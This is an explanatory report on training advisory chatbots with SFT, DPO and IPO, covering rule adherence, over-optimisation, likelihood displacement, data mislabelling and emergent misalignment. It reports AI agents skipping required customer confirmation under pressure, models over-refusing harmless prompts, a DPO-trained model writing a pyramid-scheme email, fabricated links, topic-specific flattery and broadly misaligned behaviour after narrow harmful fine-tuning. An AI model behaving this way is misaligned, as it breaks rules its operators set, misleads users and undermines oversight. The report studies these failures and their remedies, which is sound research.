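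Legal experts helped to define how the chatbot should behave. It should refuse hateful requests. If any other question could lead to a violation, it should explain why, answer a lawful version of the question, and refer the user to a specialist if necessary. The team used GPT-4o to write about 10,000 such answers, removed near-duplicates, and trained Llama 3 8B on the rest and on general property questions.

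Company lawyers wrote 60 test conversations designed to provoke violations. GPT-4o judged the trained model safer than the original in 85 per cent of them and less safe in none. Against GPT-4o itself, the trained model won 48 per cent and lost 7 per cent, with the rest tied. The judge agreed with human raters, including two legal experts, 96 per cent of the time when neither called a tie, and 64 per cent of the time when ties were included.

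In one published conversation, the trained model complied in its wording but perhaps not in its effect. A user asked for a mostly white neighbourhood in Seattle. The original model listed five, with the white share of the population in each. The trained model explained that it could not use race, then recommended four neighbourhoods on other grounds, three of which were on the original model's list. Those three may simply be popular areas, but a lawyer might still ask whether the answer steered the user. GPT-4o correctly judged the trained model's answer to be safer.

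Training on more examples of legal compliance made the model safer but could also make it less helpful, so Madani and colleagues chose a version trained on only a quarter of those examples. SFT worked well here without rejected answers, but they did not test whether adding preference pairs would have worked better.

### Sounding like the firm

A model can learn an organisation's style without learning to give better advice. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) demonstrated their training toolkit, AlignTune, on a wealth-management assistant. They trained Qwen3 4B with SFT on a public set of customer questions and answers. For DPO, the SFT model wrote two answers to each of 2,000 questions, and GPT-5 chose the one whose tone was more professional, empathetic and compliance-aware.

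DPO barely changed the scores for similarity to reference answers. BLEU, which measures word overlap, was 0.2690 after SFT and 0.2692 after DPO. BERTScore, which compares meaning, rose from 0.9134 to 0.9142. That rise is too small to support Lyngkhoi and colleagues' view that it is a sign of better tone and accuracy. They did not measure compliance.

Both trained models gave answers far more similar to the reference answers than GPT-5's were, as expected, since they had trained on answers in the same house style. In one example, a customer asks where to calculate portfolio risk. The reference answer explains how to collect past returns, work out the weight of each holding and calculate the expected return. The model trained with SFT and DPO tells the customer to log in and contact customer support, and leaves an unfilled placeholder where the phone number should be. Logging in may be a fair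 answer to "where", but the reply explains nothing about risk. Without the SFT model's answer to the same question, we can't tell which stage of training caused this.

The T-Tech study found a clearer conflict between house style and accuracy. It mainly used reinforcement learning and had no DPO or IPO version. When Stoianov and colleagues rewarded the agent for matching templates of staff answers, it beat their final version on style in 74 per cent of the decided comparisons. But an automatic judge found unsupported claims or broken rules in 23.5 per cent of its answers, against 8.6 per cent for the final version and 13.6 per cent for a model trained with SFT.

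The final version's reward included penalties for specific mistakes that professional reviewers had found, such as failing to say when a bonus would be paid. In a live trial, experts found critical errors in 0.9 per cent of the final version's conversations, compared with 3.1 per cent of the SFT model's conversations. The two models differed in several ways, so the penalties were only part of the reason for the lower error rate. Organisations that use DPO or IPO could use the same kind of review to create preference pairs in which the rejected answer contains the mistake.

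### Why a high average is not a guarantee

An average adherence rate depends on which questions the test contains. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on requests that involved one company rule at a time and on requests that combined several of the same rules. The models made errors on 2.4 to 4.2 per cent of the single-rule requests and on 16 to 49 per cent of the combined ones.

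Independent errors do not explain this jump. If a model had a separate 4.2 per cent chance of breaking each of three rules, it would break at least one about 12 per cent of the time. The models usually did one part of the task and missed the other. For example, a customer with diabetes who asks about lunch options should get product information but no personal medical advice. The savings question also involves several rules, since the bank's assistant must explain the risk, avoid naming a security and offer an appointment. Of 1,000 human-labelled cases from chatbots in use, 48 per cent involved more than one rule.

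Pressure from customers can also lead agents to break rules. *Concordat* (2026) tested agents that had to get a customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. The agents never broke this rule with cooperative customers, but when customers told them to stop asking and go ahead, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku broke it in 29 of 128 runs, and one based on GPT-4.1 in 13 of 50. These violations did not show up in the benchmark's own scores, which depended on whether the final booking was right.

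### What checks outside the model add

In the same experiment, software outside the model enforced the confirmation rule, and neither agent made an unconfirmed change in any run. The check also created more work for staff. In 13 runs, only the agent without the check completed the task, and in 11 of these the other agent had passed the customer to a human after repeated refusals to confirm.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, distinguishes concrete rules, which ordinary software can enforce, from fuzzy ones, which need a model's judgement. She treats fine-tuning, including SFT and DPO, as one layer of protection that can make violations rarer but has never eliminated them. In the Sprinklr example, a simple filter could block any reply that asks for social security digits, but it couldn't tell whether a reply properly acknowledges the customer's concerns, so training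 is more useful for that rule. The rule against recommending securities falls in between, because software could search for fund names but would also block a reply that only states a fund's fee.

A second model can check fuzzy rules, but it makes mistakes too. Choi and colleagues put a small model in front of each assistant to block prohibited requests. The assistants' scores rose to about 97 per cent on plainly prohibited requests but only 54 to 61 per cent on disguised ones, although the paper's text says that both scores exceeded 96 per cent.

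The filter also blocked many legitimate requests that looked prohibited, and the assistants' scores on these fell from 80–97 per cent to 35–38 per cent. In one of these requests, someone whose colleague has just collapsed asks for a cardiac unit's phone number. Fine-tuning a model on the rules of seven industries did about as well as the filter on disguised requests in an eighth industry, at 60–62 per cent, and mostly preserved the model's answers to permitted requests.

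Human review can catch errors that both training and software miss. Before deployment, T-Tech required critical errors in fewer than 5 per cent of the exchanges that experts reviewed. The experts found critical errors in 0.7 per cent of 722 exchanges. Even if they had found none, the true rate could still have been about 0.4 per cent. Fixed scripts did not guarantee good answers either, as experts found at least one error of some kind in 26 per cent of the old scripted bot's conversations, compared with 9 per cent of the new agent's.

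## What happens when preference optimisation is pushed too far?

When preference optimisation goes too far, a model's answers get worse while its training loss keeps improving, a problem called over-optimisation. In a 2026 study of infertility treatment, a second pass through the preference pairs cut the accuracy of a model's treatment choices from 75 to 12 per cent. IPO seems less prone to over-optimisation than DPO but can still suffer from it, and no known remedy is completely reliable.

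### How a good answer can become less likely

The DPO and IPO losses depend on the margin between two answers, not on how likely either answer is. In the savings example, the margin reached 4 because the careful answer's log-probability rose from −20 to −19 while the warm answer's fell from −18 to −21. The margin and both losses would be the same if the careful answer fell to −22 and the warm one to −24, but the careful answer would then be about a seventh as likely as before training.

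Probabilities must add up to one, so other answers become more likely, and the pair contains no information about which ones. The model might give the same advice in better words, or tell the 62-year-old to buy two technology shares instead of one.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a more extreme case than Yin and colleagues' three-answer example. The reference model gives the first two answers half the time each and never gives the third, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. One solution that minimises the DPO loss gives the third answer, which nobody rated, 90 per cent of the time, and the first 10 per cent. IPO has the same weakness. With τ = 0.1, its loss is zero when the model gives the three answers 9.93, 0.07 and 90 per cent of the time.

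Reinforcement learning with PPO rules out this solution, because its KL penalty becomes infinite if the model gives an answer that the reference model never gives.

Real language models give every text at least a tiny probability, so the example exaggerates the danger. But Xu and colleagues saw the same tendency when they trained a small network with eight questions and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one unrated answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

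### Why similar answers cause trouble

The probability of the chosen answer can fall during training, even though DPO and IPO both push it up and push the rejected answer's probability down. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traces this fall, known as likelihood displacement, to the way a model represents text.

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and stores a separate list for each token. A token gets a high score if its list closely matches the hidden state. Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for how negative a word is and one for how common it is. "No" could be (1, 1), "Never" (2, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 1).

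Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the difference between them, (−1, 1). This leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and raises the score of "Yes" by 2. "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving the hidden state away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes". Real training also adjusts the tokens' own lists of numbers, which helps the chosen word, but not always enough.

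Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on a single question with one-word answers. Each model had to say whether it would make a particular statement. The table gives the chosen word's average probability before and after its largest fall during training.

| Model | Training pair | DPO | IPO | Opposite or doubtful words that gained under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.88 → 0.01 | Yes |
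| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.62 → 0.59 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.91 → 0.66 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.99 → 0.95 | none |

IPO had smaller falls in three of the four cases, but the researchers trained it at a tenth of DPO's learning rate because it was unstable at higher rates.

Some of the shifts were harmless, such as the one in the last row, where the probability went to other spellings of "yes". The most striking result, in the first row, was temporary. After five training steps with DPO, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to lowercase "no".

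For longer answers, the researchers derived a score for how similar a pair looks to the model:

score = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden states along the chosen answer, H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The researchers grouped pairs from UltraFeedback by score and trained a model on each group. The probability of the chosen answers fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with low scores.

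The number of words two answers share did not predict the problem, so a developer cannot tell from their wording whether pairs like the two paracetamol sentences are safe to train on.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) gives another example of where the probability can go, using a very simple model that ignores word order. DPO shifts this model's probability towards texts made up only of the words that most distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one. If "risk" were the most distinctive word in the careful answer about savings, the model would drift towards writing "risk risk risk". Real models are much less crude, but the loss alone does not prevent such drift.

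### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two models refuse more harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to about 370 harmful prompts. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one.

DPO lowered the refusal rates it was meant to raise. On the training prompts, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts, and they also fell under IPO.

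In one case, the prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original answers were almost identical refusals, but after training on pairs like this, it wrote the email.

The experiment was a fairly severe test because it used the highest learning rate tried that still reduced the loss, five times the rate in the original DPO experiments. Gentler training might have done less damage. But the loss fell throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have thought the training was working.

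### How far a model can move before it gets worse

Over-optimisation also affects general quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a third method, with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people.

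With all three methods, quality first rose as the model moved away from the reference and then fell. The researchers fitted this curve to the win rates:

win rate ≈ d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence from the reference model, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Models that were only weakly constrained to stay close to the reference model often reached their best quality a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data (the first epoch), then got worse.

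Model size made a large difference. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and started to deteriorate almost immediately, regardless of method. The largest was more robust.

IPO only partly avoided the decline. It generally stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same setting, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline, but the smallest still declined. The largest may have avoided the decline only because it never moved far enough from the reference model to reach it. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single dip.

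These models are small and old by current standards, but later tests of DPO gave similar results. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained newer models on UltraFeedback. Win rates rose over the first few epochs and then dropped sharply for every base model they tried. They did not test IPO, but they list losses with a finite target, such as IPO's, among methods that sometimes help but offer no guarantee.

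A model can keep improving after one epoch, however. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several variants of DPO, reports a chat score of 46.4 after one epoch and 50.9 after two. The score peaked after three epochs and was still 50.6 after four.

A fall in the chosen answers' probability is not always a bad sign either. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality first rose as these answers became less likely, and fell only later. There is a mathematical reason to expect some fall. If the chosen answers are typical of what the reference model writes, the average change in their log-probability is

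average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-probability of answers sampled from the reference model can only fall or stay the same during training. After SFT on the chosen answers, the reference model already produces similar ones, so almost any change to the model will make them less likely on average. Whether this is harmful depends on whether the answers that replace them are better or worse.

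### Longer answers

Another common sign of over-optimisation is longer answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The preferred answers in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data.

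Smaller values of β produced longer answers, and length kept growing during training after the win rate had stopped improving. This fits the sharp loss of conciseness that Janiak and colleagues measured. In advice, the extra text can make a person miss a warning they need to read.

Park and colleagues corrected for this by changing the DPO loss to

−log σ(βh + α · (tokens in chosen − tokens in rejected))

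The added term attributes part of each preference to length. Suppose the preferred answer is a careful one of 200 tokens, the rejected answer is a warm one of 40, and α = 0.01. The term adds 1.6, so the pair's weight at the start of training is 0.17 instead of 0.50. If the shorter answer were preferred, the weight would be 0.83. The model therefore learns most from pairs in which the preferred answer is shorter.

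The correction brought answers much closer to the length they had after SFT, with no significant change in win rates. But it did not stop over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues applied it, quality still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse.

### Infertility treatment

The clearest example in an advisory setting comes from a hospital in Chengdu, China. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) trained OpenBioLLM-8B, an open medical model, on 8,201 anonymised patient records. Given a patient's history and test results, the model had to explain its reasoning and then give the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, a treatment strategy, a drug protocol to stimulate the ovaries, and a starting dose.

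The researchers first trained the model with SFT for ten epochs on 6,559 records. For DPO, they selected 1,678 samples from those records, focusing on cases the SFT model often got wrong, and set aside a tenth of them for monitoring. They used β = 0.3, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 8. Their main DPO model trained for one epoch.

They then trained two more versions to check whether the first had been trained too little. One ran for two epochs, and the other for up to ten with early stopping based on the validation loss (the loss on the monitoring samples). All the results below come from 821 other patients.

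| Measure | SFT | DPO, 1 epoch | DPO, 2 epochs | DPO, 10 epochs with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type, correct | 92.6% | 92.2% | 72% | 53.6% |
| Treatment strategy, correct | 73.8% | 75.0% | 12% | 9.4% |
| Drug protocol, correct | 63.7% | 60.9% | 38% | 18% |
| Average error in starting dose | 43.9 IU | 45.1 IU | 55.5 IU | 58.5 IU |
| At least one correct initial diagnosis | 87.5% | 41.3% | – | – |

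After one epoch, DPO was about as good as SFT at choosing the infertility type and treatment strategy, and slightly worse on the protocol and dose. But the share of patients for whom it gave at least one correct initial diagnosis had more than halved. The diagnosis was the only one of the five answers that the model wrote as free text, and another language model graded it. Average accuracy on the three multiple-choice answers was 76.0 per cent, against 76.7 for SFT, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the drop in correct diagnoses.

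After two epochs, the model did far worse than it would have by recommending standard IVF to every patient. That rule would have scored 59 per cent, because standard IVF was the right strategy for 483 of the 821 patients.

One possible explanation is that the SFT model recommended IVF too often and its mistakes supplied the rejected answers, so DPO pushed the probability of recommending IVF far too low. Another is that the model stopped writing its answers in the expected format. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

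The choice of samples may also have encouraged likelihood displacement. The general part of the DPO data included 300 cases in which the SFT model's treatment choices were all correct, and at least 700 in which only one choice was wrong. The paper implies, but does not state, that the SFT model's answers were the rejected ones. If so, many pairs contained two very similar answers, and some trained the model to avoid correct treatments.

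The collapse was surprisingly fast, given that one epoch had only about 190 updates and the learning rate was low. Liu and colleagues describe such a collapse as a well-known pattern in DPO, but *RainbowPO* shows that longer training can be harmless. The result comes from one model at one hospital, so the drop may be unusually steep.

The paper also includes a blinded review in which two doctors compared SFT with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on 100 cases and more often preferred the SFT answers. The review did not cover DPO, so GRPO's automatic scores are more relevant here. GRPO's reward ignored the initial diagnosis, yet the model still gave at least one correct diagnosis for 89.4 per cent of patients. Leaving an answer out of the training signal does not necessarily ruin it, so DPO's failure on diagnosis probably had another cause.

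### How overfitting differs in SFT

SFT can overfit too. A model that trains for too long on a few examples starts to memorise their wording and may lose other skills, as when Llama got worse at mathematics after Neuwinger and colleagues' safety training. But the damage is usually more gradual and easier to detect than with preference optimisation.

In the infertility study, DPO failed within about 380 updates, while SFT ran for about 16,400 at a hundred times the learning rate without collapsing, and its validation loss levelled off. SFT makes known good answers more likely, so even an overfitted model can usually produce answers like its examples, whereas DPO can make good and bad answers less likely at the same time.

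The loss is also a better guide to performance in SFT than in preference optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues note that a lower loss generally goes with better performance in supervised training, but they found no clear relationship between loss and summary quality among their preference-trained models of the same size. Mahadik and colleagues found much the same.

### When to stop

Early stopping helps only if developers choose when to stop by judging the model's answers. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO at the lowest validation loss did not select the best version. In the infertility study, the same kind of rule produced the worst model.

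An advisory service should therefore save several versions of the model during the first epoch, give each the same realistic questions, and have someone competent grade the full answers. It should run the first check early, because quality can peak after a quarter of an epoch.

A fall in the probability of the chosen answers can be an additional warning. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 DPO settings on customer-service agents for airlines, shops and banks. One setting reduced the banking score to 0.01, and another made the agent lose its ability to handle airline and shop requests. The change in the chosen answers' probability was a better guide to which versions were good than the margin was. But a moderate fall can accompany real improvement, so a fall is only a reason to read the answers and check whether they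 are bad.

### A stronger tie to the reference model

One option is a larger β. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) used β = 0.5 to train a model to avoid a subject when told to, like the car maker's assistant that may not mention other manufacturers. The success rate rose from 65.6 to 80.2 per cent after one epoch, then to 81.2 per cent after two and 82.8 per cent after three. The paper suggests that the high β may explain why later epochs changed little.

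Raising β does not always prevent collapse. The infertility study used β = 0.3, three times the common setting, and its model still collapsed. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting, but that a large β also limits what the model can learn.

The paper proposes adding a chi-squared penalty. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, while chi-squared divergence is based on the average of that number itself. An answer that becomes 1,000 times more likely counts as 6.9 in the first average and 1,000 in the second. The new penalty therefore strongly discourages large shifts towards answers the reference model would hardly ever give.

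Developers can also vary the strength of the penalty during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that this gave better peak performance than ordinary DPO.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that how far a model can move from the reference before quality starts to fall must also depend on the number of comparisons. A clinic with a few hundred comparisons should probably keep its model closer to the reference than a company with 100,000.

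### Adding SFT on the chosen answers

Another remedy, which PlurPO also used, is to add an SFT term to the preference loss:

total loss = DPO loss + λ · SFT loss on the chosen answer

λ sets the weight of the SFT term. In the savings example, the two outcomes with a margin of 4 no longer have the same loss. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 2.41 if the careful answer's log-probability rises to −19, and 2.71 if it falls to −22.

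In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the added term made the chosen refusals more likely and prevented the drop in refusal rates. IPO needed a much larger weight (1,000) because its loss is on a larger scale.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives a theoretical case in which DPO fails even with an SFT term. Barla and colleagues also compared DPO plus an SFT term with a chi-squared method and their own method, PEPO. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting model on AlpacaEval 2, using the best epoch for each method.

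| Model | DPO with SFT term | Chi-squared method | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.7% | 70.7% | 76.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |

PEPO trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours answers to which all of them give a high probability. In its basic form, it takes the lowest probability that any model gives each answer, then rescales the results to add up to one. If three models gave a doubtful drug recommendation probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.02, it would count as 0.02 before rescaling. This suits advice, where a high probability from only one model is a poor reason to recommend something. But all the models have to run whenever someone asks a question, and the method does not produce a single model that developers can train further.

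### Better and fresher pairs

Developers can also remove the pairs most likely to cause likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of refusal pairs with the lowest similarity scores, after adjusting for length. DPO on these pairs increased refusals by more than adding an SFT term had. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept.

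The filtered set had only about 18 pairs, so this model also had much less training, which may explain part of the benefit. The log-probability of the chosen refusals still fell by 28 to 46 points, although the models refused more often. Presumably, much of the lost probability went to other refusals.

Pairs with a clear contrast also worked. After training on human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer, the chosen refusals became more likely and refusal rates did not drop. This run used a fifth of the learning rate, so the better pairs may not fully explain the result. Even so, a service that trains a model to warn about concentration risk should be wary of pairing two careful answers just because one reads slightly better.

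On-policy pairs can help because they show raters what the model currently writes. Xu and colleagues report that DPO works better when the preference data resemble the model's own answers. But the pairs that made Llama refuse less were also on-policy, so using on-policy pairs is not enough alone. The model wrote the answers in those pairs before training began, and nobody rated the harmful answers that became more likely later.

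Collecting new pairs during training, as in online IPO, addresses that problem. If the model in Xu and colleagues' three-answer example wrote new answers after training, most would be the unrated third one, and raters could compare it with the first. If they preferred the first, further training would make the third less likely. But an advisory service's experts would have to rate new answers in every round, which removes much of the saving that makes DPO attractive.

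## Does the trained behaviour hold up outside the training data?

Behaviour learned through SFT or DPO often fails outside the training data, and neither method reliably holds up better than the other. A model can fail on new questions, learn mistakes and accidental patterns from its data, or lose a behaviour when developers train it again for another purpose. Most of the evidence concerns refusals of harmful requests, because these are easy to count. The main studies did not test IPO.

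### Near-perfect training scores, no refusals

Manacá is a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese, developed at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three attempts to make it refuse harmful requests with DPO:

1. The first used pairs from a public dataset, none of them written by Manacá. The model over-optimised and did not become safer.
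2. The second used on-policy pairs, with a good refusal as the chosen answer and the model's own harmful reply as the rejected one.
3. The third used about 28,400 published pairs and a second public dataset on a newer version of the model. It also failed, though the paper gives no figures.

The second attempt is the most informative. A short run of 24 steps changed almost nothing. The team then doubled the learning rate and trained for 153 steps, after which the model ranked nearly all the training pairs correctly. Yet it refused none of 16 new harmful prompts, and apparently none of four prompts from the training data. With only 16 new prompts, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 17 per cent, but the training had clearly not worked.

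### Why the margin can grow while the answers stay the same

DPO compares the probabilities of two fixed answers, but a model writing its own answer chooses one token at a time from its whole vocabulary. If it almost never chooses the opening words of a refusal, it will almost never write one, even if training has made the full refusal much more likely than before.

This is a rough reconstruction from the published figures. Menezes and colleagues report a margin of 1.03 after multiplying by β = 0.1, so the margin h was about 10.3 before multiplying. The log-probability of the chosen refusals rose by about 8.5, and that of the rejected answers fell by about 1.8. The chosen refusals therefore became roughly 5,000 times as likely, so likelihood displacement doesn't explain the failure.

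If a refusal has 40 tokens and the gain is spread evenly over them, each token becomes only 24 per cent more likely. If the model used to begin with "Sorry" once in 1,000 answers, it would now do so 1.2 times in 1,000.

The training scores were also less impressive than they sound. DPO counts a pair as correct if the chosen answer has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began, even if it is still far less likely. DPO also has no perfect margin, although the paper describes the margin of 1.03 as perfect. At that margin, the loss would still be about 0.31, down from 0.69. Longer or stronger training might have changed the answers.

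*MedLLM* found the same mismatch in a very small medical model. It suggests that DPO at that size sharpens distinctions the model can already make without adding knowledge. A bank could have a similar problem if its model learned to rank the careful savings answer higher but still began its own replies with "What an exciting step!"

### What SFT achieved on the same project

SFT trains the model directly on the text of the refusal, including its first word. The Manacá team trained on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to harmless requests and 1,700 general examples. The final model refused 97.2 per cent of 218 new harmful prompts, up from between about 1 and 3 per cent before this training. It also refused 9.2 per cent of 184 harmless prompts.

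An automatic check counted six replies to harmful prompts as failures. The team read them and found that four were refusals with unexpected wording and one was harmful. The paper does not account for the sixth.

The model refused far fewer harmless prompts when its training data included more general examples. An earlier version, with only 10.6 per cent general data, refused half of the harmless prompts in a small test. In a controlled comparison, raising the general share from 10 to 50 per cent cut needless refusals from 32.4 to 5.9 per cent. Refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 100 to 87.5 per cent, a difference of two prompts out of 16.

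The comparison between the methods favoured SFT. The best-documented DPO attempt used an older version of Manacá and a small dataset, while the team corrected the SFT data over three rounds. SFT also worked on that older version after DPO had failed, but the tests were small.

SFT also left the model sensitive to changes in conversation layout, the fixed text that software puts around a user's question. Menezes and colleagues tested this before the safety training. With the layout from training, the model gave its chosen tokens an average probability of 0.66. With three other common layouts, the figure was 0.35 and the answers got much worse. The model answered one question about photosynthesis by describing a photograph. The test had only four questions, but it suggests that an advisory service should retest its model after changing the software around it.

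### Wrong labels

Researchers often study labelling errors by adding random ones. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps the chosen and rejected answers in each pair with a fixed probability. The formulas for the best margin show what such errors do. If a share p of raters prefers the careful answer and a fraction ε of the labels is swapped, the share recorded in the data is

p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

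If one answer is preferred with probability p = 0.8 and one label in ten is swapped at random, the labels favour that answer with probability p′ = 0.74. DPO's best margin with β = 0.1 falls from 13.9 to 10.5, and IPO's with τ = 0.1 falls from 3 to 2.4. Random errors weaken the preference but reverse it only when more than half the labels are wrong.

This calculation assumes many judgements of the same pair. If each pair has only one label, a pair with its labels swapped has a target in the wrong direction. That target is infinite for DPO and 5 for IPO, and only correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh it. Real errors also tend to cluster on particular subjects, where there may be few correct pairs.

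OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after SFT but complied with them after DPO. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, traces the change to the preference data. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between the harmful answers and the earlier refusals. They then searched the 378,000 DPO pairs for chosen and rejected answers that differed in the same way. In the closest matches, the chosen answer usually complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

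The team retrained the model on corrected data and tested it on 120 harmful prompts. Removing the 30,000 closest matches reduced harmful answers by 63 per cent, and swapping labels on the closest matches reduced them by 78 per cent. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the answers from the four worst reduced harmful answers by 84 per cent. Removing the closest matches did not hurt performance in mathematics or instruction-following, and it did not increase needless refusals. Swapping labels slightly lowered the mathematics score.

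Whether all these pairs were mislabelled is partly a matter of judgement. In one of the closest matches, the chosen answer was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which some raters would reasonably prefer to a refusal. The dataset also had the opposite fault, as in a pair where the chosen answer refused to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. An advisory service that buys or generates pairs from several sources could have an expert grade a sample from each, since a few sources may cause most of the damage.

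### Lessons nobody intended

Preference pairs can teach a model something unwanted even when their labels are defensible. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) examines Dolci, the public set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the Olmo 3 models. The researchers ran the pairs through a model whose internal features they had interpreted, and looked for concepts more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. Goodfire reports that these differences predicted what DPO would change in the model, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation (R² of 0.9).

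The company trained several Llama models, mostly on Dolci, and found three changes that matter for advice. The models became more willing to answer some harmful requests. They also gave many more web links, especially on sensitive subjects, and almost all of them were invented. Finally, the models began praising users for nonsensical ideas about physics, although their average sycophancy hardly changed.

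Invented links could do real harm, because someone looking for debt counselling or a crisis service might get a convincing address that leads nowhere. Raters who do not click the links may prefer such an answer. The flattery about physics suggests that an average score can hide a problem confined to one topic. A model could also flatter people only when they describe an investment theory, and a general sycophancy test would not detect it.

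In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the paper behind Goodfire's article, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small share of the data could teach a trait. For 5 per cent of the prompts in both the SFT and DPO data, they used answers that showed a trait such as overconfidence, formality or avoidance of conflict. This was enough to produce each trait in Llama 3.1 8B. In another version, the answers mentioned goblins, and the trained model then brought up goblins in about half of its answers, even on unrelated subjects. Both training stages contained the altered answers, so DPO was not solely responsible.

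The researchers also tried to stop the model from learning these traits. One method removes the data that contain the trait. Another subtracts a score for the trait from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and λ sets the size of the correction. Park and colleagues added a similar correction for length to DPO. In a third method, the training prompts include an instruction to show the trait, so training does less to encourage the trait when the instruction is absent.

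These methods greatly reduced the planted traits, but removing only the affected words was less reliable for traits spread across a whole answer. On Dolci, Goodfire restored much of the lost safety while keeping DPO's other gains, but only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery about physics. Goodfire is building the methods into a product, so independent tests would be useful.

### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

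Training on harmful answers in one narrow field can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first found this effect, called emergent misalignment, with SFT. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or personal finance, using about 6,000 questions per field. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, which is a problem for advisory services because reviewers are more likely to miss them.

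*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports similar results for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. After SFT on narrow sets of harmful answers, the model gave misaligned replies to open-ended questions 18 to 39 per cent of the time. Fewer than 1 per cent of its replies were incoherent, so general incoherence does not explain the misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. It usually appeared after the model had almost finished learning the narrow task. With medical data, stopping training early prevented wider untruthfulness in 67 per cent of cases.

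Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, ran the most direct comparison of SFT and DPO. They used 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers and marked the harmful answer in each pair as chosen. In one example, a 27-year-old with credit-card debt has just started a job where the employer matches pension contributions. The harmful answer is to put off the pension until the debt is gone, and the sound one is to claim the full match first.

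They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with either SFT on the harmful answers or DPO on the pairs. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight fields of advice, including law, careers and relationships. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful answer a higher average log-probability per token than the other answer in the pair.

| Model and training subject | Before training | SFT | DPO |
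|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% |
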